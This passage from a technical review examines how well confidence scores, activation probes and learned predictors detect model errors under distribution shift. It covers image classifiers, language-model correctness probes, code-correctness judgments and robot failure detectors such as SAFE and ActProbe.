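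However, the gap can widen without the ranking getting worse. If the ordering is random, the gap at low coverage equals the overall error rate. If that rate rose from 10% to 40%, the gap would grow from 10 to 40 points while AUROC stayed at 0.5.

### Where other scores help

Margin scores plausibly have an advantage over softmax confidence under mild shifts. In a two-dimensional example from Liang and colleagues, a margin score rejects the points closest to the class boundaries, while softmax confidence rejects those closest to the centre of the plot. Small random displacements push many points just across a boundary, where the margin score rejects them. Larger displacements mix the classes thoroughly, and the margin score loses its advantage at high coverage.

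They also tested both scores on real classifiers. The table gives average error rates over all levels of coverage and over coverage up to 10%, where the classifier gives only its most confident answers. Every shifted test set also contains familiar inputs.

| Test set | Softmax, all coverage | Margin, all coverage | Softmax, up to 10% | Margin, up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 3.4% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
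| ImageNet with corrupted images | 5.9% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet with new classes | 12.6% | 11.7% | 13.1% | 1.0% |
| Wildlife photographs with new locations | 10.1% | 10.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Amazon reviews with new reviewers | 14.0% | 14.2% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the margin removed most of the high-confidence errors, including those on new classes. It did the same on familiar images, so it seems to correct a weakness in that classifier's softmax scores rather than a problem specific to unfamiliar inputs. For new camera locations and new reviewers, the margin and softmax confidence performed about equally. Kalita and Singh also found no advantage for the margin on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where its AUROC was 0.807, compared with 0.815 for softmax confidence.

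A later benchmark largely confirms the FD-Shifts result. Shin and Kim compared 20 scores across 385 combinations of ImageNet classifier and shift, and most of the alternatives did worse than softmax confidence. Their own score, CANARY, combines softmax confidence with a measure of how typical an image is of its predicted class. It measures typicality after removing the main directions of variation from the features, because these mostly repeat the information in softmax confidence. CANARY matched or beat the AUROC of softmax confidence in 379 of the 385 combinations, but the gains were small, averaging 0.001 for a vision transformer and 0.009 for the classifier with the weakest softmax ranking.

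Some scores beat softmax confidence on one kind of shift but do worse on another. For the same vision transformer, a score based on the distance to the nearest decision boundary had an AUROC of 0.856 on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, compared with 0.827 for softmax confidence. On images with added noise, it had 0.814, compared with 0.858. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), adding feature distance to two confidence scores made error detection worse on familiar data. A developer who doesn't know which shift to expect therefore has little reason to expect a large gain from replacing softmax confidence.

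### Both the ranking and the scale get worse

Confidence separates correct predictions from errors less well on unfamiliar inputs, as measured by AUROC. For Shin and Kim's vision transformer, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.878 on familiar ImageNet photographs, between 0.853 and 0.860 on the main groups of corruptions, and 0.827 on artistic renditions. It fell to 0.684 on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. On that same set, the AUROC for ResNet-50, an older type of network, was 0.554, barely better than guessing.

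Deliberate attacks can make a model's confidence misleading. Kalita and Singh made tiny changes to images to push classifiers towards wrong answers. On a mixture of clean and attacked images, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.32, which means errors tended to receive higher confidence than correct answers.

The scale of confidence can fail even more severely than its ranking of errors. *ShiftGuard* reports average confidence of 98.1% and accuracy of 92.4% on familiar images, a gap of about six points. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, Kalita and Singh found that average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 points. Across all their corruptions, however, AUROC fell only from 0.920 to 0.835. Confidence can therefore help decide which cases to check first even when it is far too high to use as a probability or to estimate an error rate. Recalibrating it with labels from the new setting could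 correct the scale but would do little for the ranking.

Improving the ranking takes extra information. Kalita and Singh obtained some by slightly blurring, rotating or otherwise altering each image and checking whether the classifier's answer changed. On clean images, adding this signal to confidence barely helped. On noisy images, the response to blurring alone gave an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes afterwards was probably caused by the noise.

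They then trained a predictor on labelled errors, using both confidence and these responses, and compared it with one that used confidence alone. With labelled examples of the same corruption, adding the responses raised AUROC on noisy images by 0.13. With labels for other corruptions, including other types of noise, the gain was 0.067. With labels for only blur, weather and digital corruptions, it was 0.002. When blur was the unlabelled family instead, adding the responses lowered AUROC by 0.046.

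## Do predictors trained on a language model's errors work on new subjects and tasks?

A predictor trained on a language model's labelled errors often works on new questions of a similar kind, but loses much of its accuracy on new tasks. When those tasks have short answers, the probability the model assigns to its own answer tends to predict errors better, and it requires no failure labels. Trained predictors are also much better at identifying hard questions than wrong answers, which makes some of them seem to transfer better than they do.

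### How a correctness probe is built

Most of these predictors are probes, which are small classifiers that take a larger model's internal activations as input. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers. A correctness probe learns which patterns in these numbers go with right and wrong answers. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built one of the simplest kinds in six steps:

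1. Give the model a question and record the activations at the question's last token, before the model generates any of its answer.
2. Let the model answer, and label the answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference.
3. Average the activations over the questions it answered correctly, giving *μ*₁, and over those it answered incorrectly, giving *μ*₀.
4. Score any new question by its position along the line from *μ*₀ to *μ*₁.
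5. Repeat this for different layers and keep the layer that best separates the two groups on held-out questions.
6. Test the finished probe on other datasets without changing it.

With *w* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀ and *μ* the midpoint between the two averages, a question with activations *h* has the score

score(*h*) = (*h* − *μ*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖.

Suppose a layer had only two activations per token, with averages of (4, 1) for correct answers and (1, 5) for incorrect ones. The difference between these averages, *w*, is (3, −4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 3). A new question with activations (4, 3) scores (1.5 × 3 + 0 × −4) / 5 = 0.9, which puts it on the side of the correct answers. Reversing the sign turns this into a failure score.

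Other researchers replace the difference of averages with logistic regression or a small neural network, and many also use activations from the answer. A question-only probe like this one can predict an error before the model starts answering, but it has no information about what the answer will be.

### From trivia to other facts

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probes on TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, and tested them on five other datasets. They compared the probes with the confidence that the language model stated when asked, and with a classifier that used only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate model. The table gives the average AUROC over six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

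| Test questions | Probe | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same dataset) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The classifier based on question text was slightly better than the activation probe on trivia but transferred worse, and on simple sums it ranked failures and successes in the wrong order. This suggests that the classifier had learned features of trivia questions that happened to correlate with errors, while the activations held more general information about whether the model could answer correctly. The probe was not always the best predictor. For the largest model, for example, stated confidence beat it on simple sums, 0.91 to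 0.84.

On GSM8K, a set of multi-step word problems, the probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60 for every model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness differently. But the probes did well on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so the problem may be multi-step reasoning rather than arithmetic.

Training on more trivia labels did not improve the probe's result on GSM8K, which stayed close to chance. A probe trained on only 160 labelled trivia questions transferred well to other facts, and one trained on 2,560 did as well as one trained on the full set of about 48,500. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well on other GSM8K problems. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) also used labels from mathematics to predict success in mathematics from activations recorded before the answer. Their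 probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an average AUROC of 0.79 over three maths datasets, compared with 0.68 for a classifier based on the words in the question. They did not test whether probes trained on mathematics worked on code.

Probes trained on the narrower datasets sometimes transferred well, but less consistently than those trained on the more varied trivia questions. The directions *w* learned from different narrow datasets were mostly at right angles to each other. In a narrow dataset, more features can correlate with errors by coincidence.

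Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, although the prompt asked for an answer. These questions had the lowest probe scores, below those the models answered incorrectly. The probe may therefore measure something like the model's confidence in its knowledge.

The labels in this experiment recorded whether the model answered correctly. Many related probes are instead trained on statements labelled true or false, regardless of what the model knows about them. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested such probes on statements about invented places, drugs and words, which the models could not have learned about. The probes often classified these statements as true or false with high confidence, and they transferred poorly between statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. A probe that had a third class for unknown statements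 and used every token instead of only the last transferred better. A probe trained only on true and false statements has no examples labelled as unknown to the model, although missing knowledge is a common cause of errors.

### Learning from many models' records

A failure predictor can work without access to activations. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to estimate the probability that an answer was correct from the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote it. They trained it on eight models' graded answers to MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects.

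This predictor worked on models whose records it had never seen. Its AUROC on Phi-3-mini's answers was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on that model's own record. On answers from Qwen3-32B, a larger model, the two predictors' AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.877 and 0.876.

When Xiao and colleagues applied the MMLU-trained predictor to TriviaQA answers, it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones about as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.896 versus 0.895). But its probabilities differed from the actual rate of correct answers by 10.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3 points for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. Adjusting the probabilities with labels for 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the difference to 3.1 points. Both datasets consist of knowledge questions, so the shift between them is fairly small.

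The predictor succeeds partly by checking answers rather than by having learned where models fail. It is itself a language model that may know the right answer, and its accuracy rose by seven percentage points when it received the chosen answer as well as the question. Checking helps on any subject the predictor knows well, but helps little on questions that are too hard for it.

Xiao and colleagues found that models had almost no advantage over other models in predicting their own errors. When trained to predict from the question alone whether Llama3-70B would answer correctly, Llama3-70B itself was 77.6% accurate and Qwen2.5-72B was 78.2% accurate. The trivia probes, whose results seem to conflict with this, did gain an advantage from internal activations, but only over a simple classifier of question text rather than another large language model. Their advantage also appeared only on new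 datasets, whereas Xiao and colleagues made their comparison within MMLU.

### ProbeDrift

Studies of correctness probes have reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they test different probes on different shifts between training and test data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* by training more than 2,000 probes for a benchmark called ProbeDrift. Three of its six test datasets have short answers, averaging about two words, and the other three have long answers, averaging about 38 words. Two of the long-answer datasets consist of news summaries. For each test dataset, they trained probes on five different selections of data, each with 1,800 labelled examples.

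The benchmark scores each probe by its prediction-rejection ratio. The calculation starts by discarding the answers the probe rates least reliable, one after another, and recording the average correctness of those that remain. The area under the resulting curve is AUC_probe. Discarding answers at random gives AUC_random, and discarding them in the best possible order gives AUC_oracle. The ratio is

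PRR = (AUC_probe − AUC_random) / (AUC_oracle − AUC_random).

PRR is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for random guessing and negative for a ranking worse than random. For the earlier table of ten cases, the three areas are 0.811, 0.600 and 0.887, so PRR is (0.811 − 0.600) / (0.887 − 0.600), or 0.74, while AUROC is 0.83. Unlike AUROC, PRR can also use grades for partly correct answers.

The table shows results for the most robust type of probe, a small neural network whose input is the activations from a middle layer, averaged over the answer's tokens. The last row uses no failure labels and ranks answers by sequence probability, the probability the model gives to its whole answer. This is the closest equivalent of softmax confidence for generated text.

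| Training data | Example for a test on TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B, short answers | Gemma-2-9B, short answers | Llama-3.1-8B, long answers | Gemma-2-9B, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets | Six sets of questions, three of summaries | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | Medical questions | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
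| Several datasets, different task | Three sets of summaries | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, different task | Dialogue summaries | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| None (sequence probability) | – | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

On short answers, Llama's probe beat sequence probability only when it had labels from the test dataset itself. With labels from other datasets, it did better than chance but worse than sequence probability, which needs no labels. Stacey and colleagues tested 11 probe-based methods, and only one beat sequence probability on short answers from a new dataset. It did so for one model in one setting, with a PRR of 0.59 compared with 0.57, and it uses sequence probability as part of its own score.

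On long answers, probes trained on other datasets were close to chance, as was sequence probability.

The rows are only roughly in order of distance. A single set of medical questions was less useful for testing Llama's short answers than three sets of summaries, even though it involved the same task. Variety in the labels may explain this, as it may for the trivia probes, but the datasets also differ in length, subject and difficulty. Small differences in the table mean little because each figure comes from one training run. When Stacey and colleagues repeated the different-task test five times on a smaller version of the benchmark, the standard deviation was 0.05.

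### Why the probes stop working

The activations still contain information about correctness in the new datasets. Simple linear probes performed well when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them separately on each dataset. But the relation between activations and correctness seems to change between datasets, so a probe trained on one fails on another. For example, a feature that responds to obscure names might predict errors on trivia questions but not in summaries, where the model can copy the names from the article.

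The change is clearest on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with long answers. A linear probe fitted to PubMedQA had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the correctness of new PubMedQA answers. A probe fitted to summaries had a correlation of 0.55 with correctness on its training data, but −0.09 on PubMedQA. If the relation between the probe's inputs and correctness does change between tasks, reweighting the labelled examples can't repair the probe.

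How well a probe transfers depends partly on which activations it uses. With short answers from Llama, switching from a middle layer to the final layer reduced PRR from 0.63 to 0.54 on the training dataset, but from 0.35 to −0.14 when the labels came from several sets of summaries. Averaging activations over the whole answer also transferred better than using only the last token. In a smaller comparison covering both models, averaging scored 0.58 and the last token 0.57 on the training dataset, but after a change of task they scored 0.25 and 0.09. Larger probe networks made little difference, and four times as much training data brought only small, inconsistent gains.

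A developer who tests a probe only on its own dataset could easily miss these differences. Scores of 0.58 and 0.57 give almost no reason to prefer one option over the other. To compare them, the developer needs labels from at least one dataset that the probe did not train on, and the best option for that dataset may still not be the best for the next.

### Who decides what counts as an error

The results on long answers depend heavily on the grading method. Stacey and colleagues mainly used AlignScore, a model that estimates how consistent an answer is with a reference answer. They also tried GPT-5 as a judge. The table shows how Llama's probe performed on PubMedQA with each grader.

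| Grader in training | Grader in testing | Trained on PubMedQA | Trained on nine other datasets | Trained on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |

When GPT-5 did all the grading, the probe's score fell by between a third and just over half on PubMedQA but stayed well above chance. The near-total collapse under AlignScore is therefore partly due to the grading. AlignScore gave low marks to answers that were only "yes" or "no", so a probe trained with it may partly have learned to recognize short replies. The last row shows that the two graders' labels differ so much that a probe trained on one grader's labels can be useless for predicting the other's, even on the same dataset.

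### Backing off to the model's own probability

Because probes do best near their training data and sequence probability needs no training, Stacey and colleagues combined them in a method called Hybrid Back-Off. It measures how far an answer's activations lie from the training data and ranks this distance among those of the training examples. If *R* is the rank as a fraction, from 0 for the closest to 1 for the farthest, the weight on sequence probability is

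*W* = *R* + 0.5 if *R* ≤ 0.5, and *W* = 1 otherwise.

The probe has the remaining weight, 1 − *W*. For an answer with *R* = 0.2, sequence probability counts for 70% of the combined score and the probe for 30%. The probe has no influence on answers beyond the median distance. The method first converts both scores to ranks within the test set, so as tested it can't score answers one at a time as they arrive.

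For Llama's short answers, the combination had a PRR of 0.66 on the training dataset, better than either score alone, and 0.61 when trained on nine other datasets. In the three settings farther from the training data, its PRR was 0.57, the same as for sequence probability. The method therefore avoids the harm of using a probe too far from its labeled data, but it doesn't make the probe useful there. It also requires sequence probability to be informative. Sequence probability was not informative for Llama's long answers, and the combination reduced PRR on the training dataset from 0.32 to 0.20.

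### Errors in code

Computer programs allow a stricter test, because running them shows whether they work. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models write up to ten programs for each of several hundred problems. They then showed each model its own programs and asked it to judge in one word whether each program was correct.

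A predictor can therefore target either program correctness, which is whether the program passes its tests, or verdict correctness, which is whether the model judged the program correctly. For example, a model that rejects a broken program has given a correct verdict on an incorrect program. Both models were mediocre judges, and their accuracy, averaged over passing and failing programs, was between 57% and 74%.

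The study tests probes across programming languages and across benchmarks. In the language test, a probe is trained on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested on programs in another of the three, written for new problems. In the benchmark test, it is trained on one benchmark and tested on the other. The benchmarks are LiveCodeBench, which has programming-contest problems, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries. The table gives the AUROC of a linear probe and of the model's own confidence, measured as the probability the model assigns to "yes" or to its verdict. The last two columns are for probes trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench.

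| Model and target | Probe, same language | Probe, new language | Confidence, new language | Probe, new benchmark | Confidence, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, program | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.755 | 0.656 | 0.650 |
| gpt-oss-20b, program | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.691 | 0.575 | 0.648 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, verdict | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.643 | 0.480 | 0.552 |
| gpt-oss-20b, verdict | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.536 | 0.478 | 0.598 |

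In a new language, the probes' AUROC fell by about 0.1 or more, and they had little or no advantage over confidence in predicting program correctness. For gpt-oss's verdicts, confidence was so uninformative that the weakened probe was still much better. Probes for verdict correctness did no better than guessing when moved from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, and in the opposite direction their AUROCs were only 0.516 and 0.476.

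Campos and colleagues also tried to improve transfer by training a probe only on the part of the activations that determines the verdict. To find this part, they searched for six directions along which copying the activations from one prompt to another also transferred the verdict. Training on these directions raised AUROC from 0.668 to 0.728 for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts in a new language. It did not significantly improve on the best other method for gpt-oss, or for program correctness in either model, so the activations that control a model's verdict may not show whether the verdict is right.

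### Hard problems and wrong answers

A predictor can get a good AUROC over many problems just by recognizing the hard ones. Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of two problems. Nine work on the easy problem and one works on the hard problem. A predictor gives every program for the hard problem the same high failure score and every program for the easy problem the same low one. Of the 100 pairs of one failed and one working program, the predictor ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, so its AUROC is 0.90. But its AUROC within each problem is 0.5, because it can't distinguish working programs from failed ones there.

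Campos and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they predicted program correctness in a new language. Across methods and models, AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 over all problems, but only from 0.58 to 0.64 when they compared programs written for the same problem. The predictors transferred largely because they distinguished difficult problems from easier ones.

A further test supports this explanation. Campos and colleagues trained a probe on activations from the end of the problem description, before Qwen3-Coder had written any code. In familiar languages its AUROC was 0.891, compared with 0.886 for a probe that had access to the finished program. But for gpt-oss, access to the program raised AUROC from 0.720 to 0.851. The gpt-oss probe could also tell working from broken programs for the same problem fairly well in familiar languages (AUROC 0.772), but less well in a new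 language (0.609).

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* and *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) both predicted code failures before the model had written anything. In the second study, a probe had an AUROC of 0.881 on new problems from its training benchmark, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. But prompt length is a weak baseline. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a classifier that used only the words of the problem had an AUROC of 0.86 for one coding model, compared with 0.91 for the probe. For another model, the classifier did slightly better than the probe, at 0.83 compared with 0.81.

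*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Across different questions, a good classifier of the visible text predicted errors about as well as the models' activations did, but the activations still helped to distinguish a right from a wrong answer to the same question.

Whether a predictor needs this ability depends on its use. A predictor that recognizes hard problems can help a developer decide which ones need careful testing or a stronger model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes this way to choose among models of different cost, and matched the best model's accuracy on a maths benchmark for 70% less. The same predictor is little help in choosing the best of ten programs for one problem.

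### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The more optimistic results mostly come from tests where the new subject or task is closer to the one the predictor was trained on. Moving from trivia to the birth years of famous people changes the subject, but the model still has to recall a fact. Moving from summaries to questions changes the task, and moving from trivia to GSM8K replaces recall with multi-step reasoning. The two code benchmarks require different kinds of programs, and that difference was enough to make verdict probes useless.

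Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not compare their probes with sequence probability, the baseline that beat almost every transferred probe in ProbeDrift. Their results therefore show that activations carry transferable information, but not that a probe is the best way to rank finished answers. However, a question-only probe can be used before the model has produced an answer, when sequence probability is not yet available. Stacey and colleagues reviewed recent papers on probes and found that 46% lacked a strong label-free baseline, 54% tested only one type of shift and no two used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets.

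Label-based prediction can also be worthwhile after a large drop in performance if the baseline is weak. In the code study, the probes for gpt-oss lost about as much on verdicts as Qwen3-Coder's did when the language changed. But the gpt-oss probes still beat confidence by 0.13, while Qwen3-Coder's beat it by less than 0.03.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

All of these experiments used models with at most 72 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models, and ProbeDrift's main results come from models with eight and nine billion. Predictors could work better or worse on larger models. Among the six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, predictors for the largest transferred best overall. Their AUROC on Olympic medals was 0.77, compared with 0.59 to 0.68 for the smaller models, but on GSM8K it was 0.50, the lowest of the six.

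Longer reasoning may make failures harder to predict in advance. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b from low to high, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This may be because the outcome then depends more on steps the model takes after the probe makes its prediction. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the AUROC to 0.76. But at high effort, the neural network was much worse than the linear probe at predicting how often the model would solve each problem, with a rank correlation of 0.11 compared with the probe's 0.40.

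The activations continued to reflect how hard people find a problem. At high reasoning effort, a linear probe's estimates of human difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the results of students who took the same contests. As models improve, the problems they fail on become less like the ones people find hard, so a predictor that relies on human difficulty would raise more of its alarms on problems the model can solve.

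## Do robot failure detectors work on tasks with no labelled runs?

Robot failure detectors often work on tasks with no labelled runs, but most of the good results come from simulation. On a real robot, the best detectors have so far done only moderately better than guessing on such tasks. Signals based on the robot's planned movements depend less on the labelled tasks than signals based on camera images or internal activations, but they help only if failures disturb those movements.

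A neural network called a policy controls each robot in these experiments. A policy that follows written instructions is called a vision-language-action model. At each decision step, it takes in camera images, the robot's state and an instruction such as "pick up the marker and place it in the cup". It outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of movement commands. The robot usually carries out only the first part of the chunk before the policy generates a new one from new images.

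A policy that accepts any instruction can attempt far more tasks than anyone could label. Even one task can fail in many ways. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a single policy that had to put a square on a peg sometimes failed to pick up the square, sometimes dropped it early or late, and sometimes left it tilted on the peg at various angles. The paper cites an earlier method that needed about 2,000 robot attempts to train its failure classifier. Causing failures on purpose can also endanger the robot and its surroundings.

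### SAFE: a probe for robots

*SAFE* applies the idea of a correctness probe to vision-language-action models. At each step *t*, its detectors take activations from the policy's last layer, just before the policy converts them into actions, and combine them into one list of numbers, *e_t*. Each rollout has a single label, *y*, which is 1 if the rollout failed and 0 if it succeeded, so nobody has to mark when something went wrong.

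One detector, SAFE-MLP, is a small neural network *g* that looks at each step separately. A function σ turns its output into a value between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the sum of these values so far:

*s_t* = Σ_{*τ*=1…*t*} σ(*g*(*e_τ*)).

The training loss for one rollout is

*y* Σ_*t* (*t* − *s_t*) + (1 − *y*) Σ_*t* *s_t*.

Suppose the values at three steps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, so the scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2. The loss is 1.6 if the rollout succeeded and 4.4 if it failed. Training pushes the scores of successful rollouts towards zero and those of failed rollouts towards their maximum, *t*.

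The other detector, SAFE-LSTM, is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. Its score always lies between 0 and 1, and its loss at each step is

−[*y* log *s_t* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s_t*)].

Both losses treat every step of a failed rollout as a failure, including the steps before anything has gone wrong. This encourages a detector to warn early, but also to recognize tasks that the robot usually fails.

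*SAFE* argues that its detectors can transfer because failures on different tasks produce activations in the same region of activation space, which it calls the "failure zone". The evidence is a two-dimensional map that places similar activations close together. For the policy π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, activations from failed rollouts of different tasks fall in the same part of the map. In one example, the activations enter this region when the robot drops a pot.

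The failures may share a region only because π0-FAST tended to fail in similar ways. When it failed on LIBERO, its commands typically became unstable and the arm moved into odd positions outside the camera's view. Another policy, OpenVLA, tended to freeze or shake mid-task, and its failures formed small clusters scattered across the map. On a real robot, where the tasks were more varied, the map did not clearly separate failures from successes. SAFE's detectors still worked on OpenVLA, so transfer doesn't require a single failure region, but the maps don't show that robot policies have a general representation of failure.

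### Results on held-out tasks

In each LIBERO-10 test, the detectors trained on rollouts of seven tasks and were tested on the other three. SimplerEnv, a simulator that closely imitates real robot set-ups, has four tasks for each of two robots, and one task per robot was held out. On a real robot arm, three of 13 tasks were held out. The table gives AUROC averaged over several random choices of held-out tasks. The figures for labelled tasks come from rollouts that the detectors had not trained on.

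| Policy and setting | SAFE-LSTM, labelled tasks | SAFE-LSTM, held-out tasks | SAFE-MLP, labelled tasks | SAFE-MLP, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| π0 (reproduction), SimplerEnv | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Average of the simulations | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
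| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

The simulated averages fall by only three to five points, but neither simulated test includes tasks that are new to both the policy and the detector. The held-out LIBERO tasks were new only to the detector. The SimplerEnv policy had not trained in the simulator, but it had learned from real demonstrations of the set-ups that the simulator copies.

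The real-robot test comes closer. The robot's policy was trained on DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, and the researchers added no demonstrations of their 13 tasks. The policy was therefore no better prepared for the ten labelled tasks than for the other three, so the detector's fall from 0.87 on the labelled tasks to 0.64 on the others probably reflects its dependence on labels. *SAFE* suggests that failures on such varied tasks share no meaning that a detector could learn.

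The real-robot test is also harder because every task had 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts, so a detector can't raise its score by recognizing difficult tasks. That shortcut doesn't help on SimplerEnv either, because only one task per robot was held out, and SAFE-MLP still scored 0.85 there. On LIBERO, each test covers three held-out tasks, so part of the score could come from differences in difficulty between them. SAFE-MLP detected about 40% of π0-FAST's failures on LIBERO after the first step, when the robot had barely moved. These early detections must depend on the scene, the instruction or the policy's first plan rather than a visible mistake.

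### ActProbe: using only the robot's actions

The activations of a robot policy mix information about the scene with information about what the robot is doing. A probe trained on a few tasks can therefore learn to associate failure with particular objects or backgrounds. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *ActProbe* by using only the policy's action chunks, so their detector needs no access to activations. Like SAFE, the detector still learns from labelled successes and failures on its training tasks.

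ActProbe calculates two signals. Suppose each chunk contains *H* actions with *D* numbers each, and the robot carries out *s* actions before the policy plans again. Two successive chunks then overlap for *H* − *s* steps. Let *a*_{*t*+*i*|*t*} be the action that the policy plans at step *t* for step *t* + *i*. The temporal consistency error is the average squared difference between the old and new plans where they overlap:

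TCE_*t* = 1/((*H* − *s*)*D*) · Σ_{*i*=0…*H*−*s*−1} ‖*a*_{*t*+*i*|*t*−*s*} − *a*_{*t*+*i*|*t*}‖².

The action chunk magnitude measures the overall size of the planned commands:

ACM_*t* = √(Σ_{*i*=0…*H*−1} ‖*a*_{*t*+*i*|*t*}‖²).

For example, suppose each action is a single number, a chunk has four actions and the robot carries out the first two. If the old chunk is (2, 2, 3, 3), the plan for the next two steps is (3, 3). If the new chunk is (3, 3, 3, 3), the plan for those steps has not changed, so TCE is 0, and ACM is 6. If the new chunk is (1, 5, 5, 7), the two overlapping steps differ by −2 and 2, so TCE is 4, and ACM is 10. Huang and colleagues expect repeated changes of plan and oversized corrections to precede failure. OpenVLA outputs only one action at a time, so its TCE compares each action with the previous one.

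A small recurrent network estimates the probability of failure from the two signals and the elapsed time. A numerical summary of the task description sets the network's initial state, so the detector can treat the same movement differently in different tasks. For example, a large movement may be normal when opening a door but not when placing a cup.

### Early warnings and whole rollouts

Huang and colleagues compared the detectors using only the first quarter of each rollout. The table also includes two newer policies, GR00T and π0.5, which they tested in RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks.

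| Policy and simulator | SAFE-LSTM, labelled tasks | SAFE-LSTM, held-out tasks | SAFE-MLP, labelled tasks | SAFE-MLP, held-out tasks | ActProbe, labelled tasks | ActProbe, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
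| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

On held-out tasks, ActProbe averaged 0.74, compared with 0.65 for SAFE-MLP and 0.62 for SAFE-LSTM. On labelled tasks, it was no better on average than SAFE-MLP.

SAFE-LSTM's AUROC with π0 on LIBERO fell from 0.78 to 0.59 in the first-quarter test, but only from 0.77 to 0.71 in *SAFE*'s own test, which used more of each rollout. Early in a rollout, many failures have not happened yet, so a detector has to rely on indirect signs, which may differ more between tasks than the mistakes themselves. Some failures may have no early signs. In *SAFE*'s experiments, human annotators judged some failed rollouts to be on track until time ran out. The choice of held-out tasks could also explain part of the difference, because SAFE-LSTM's AUROC on π0's held-out tasks had a standard deviation of seven points between splits.

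ActProbe's own results improve as more of the rollout becomes available. In a separate set of runs, its AUROC on held-out tasks was:

| Policy and simulator | First quarter | First half | Whole rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

For OpenVLA and GR00T, the gap between labelled and held-out tasks was about four points in the first quarter of the rollout and had disappeared by the end. Comparing whole rollouts would therefore have hidden most of the loss on new tasks.

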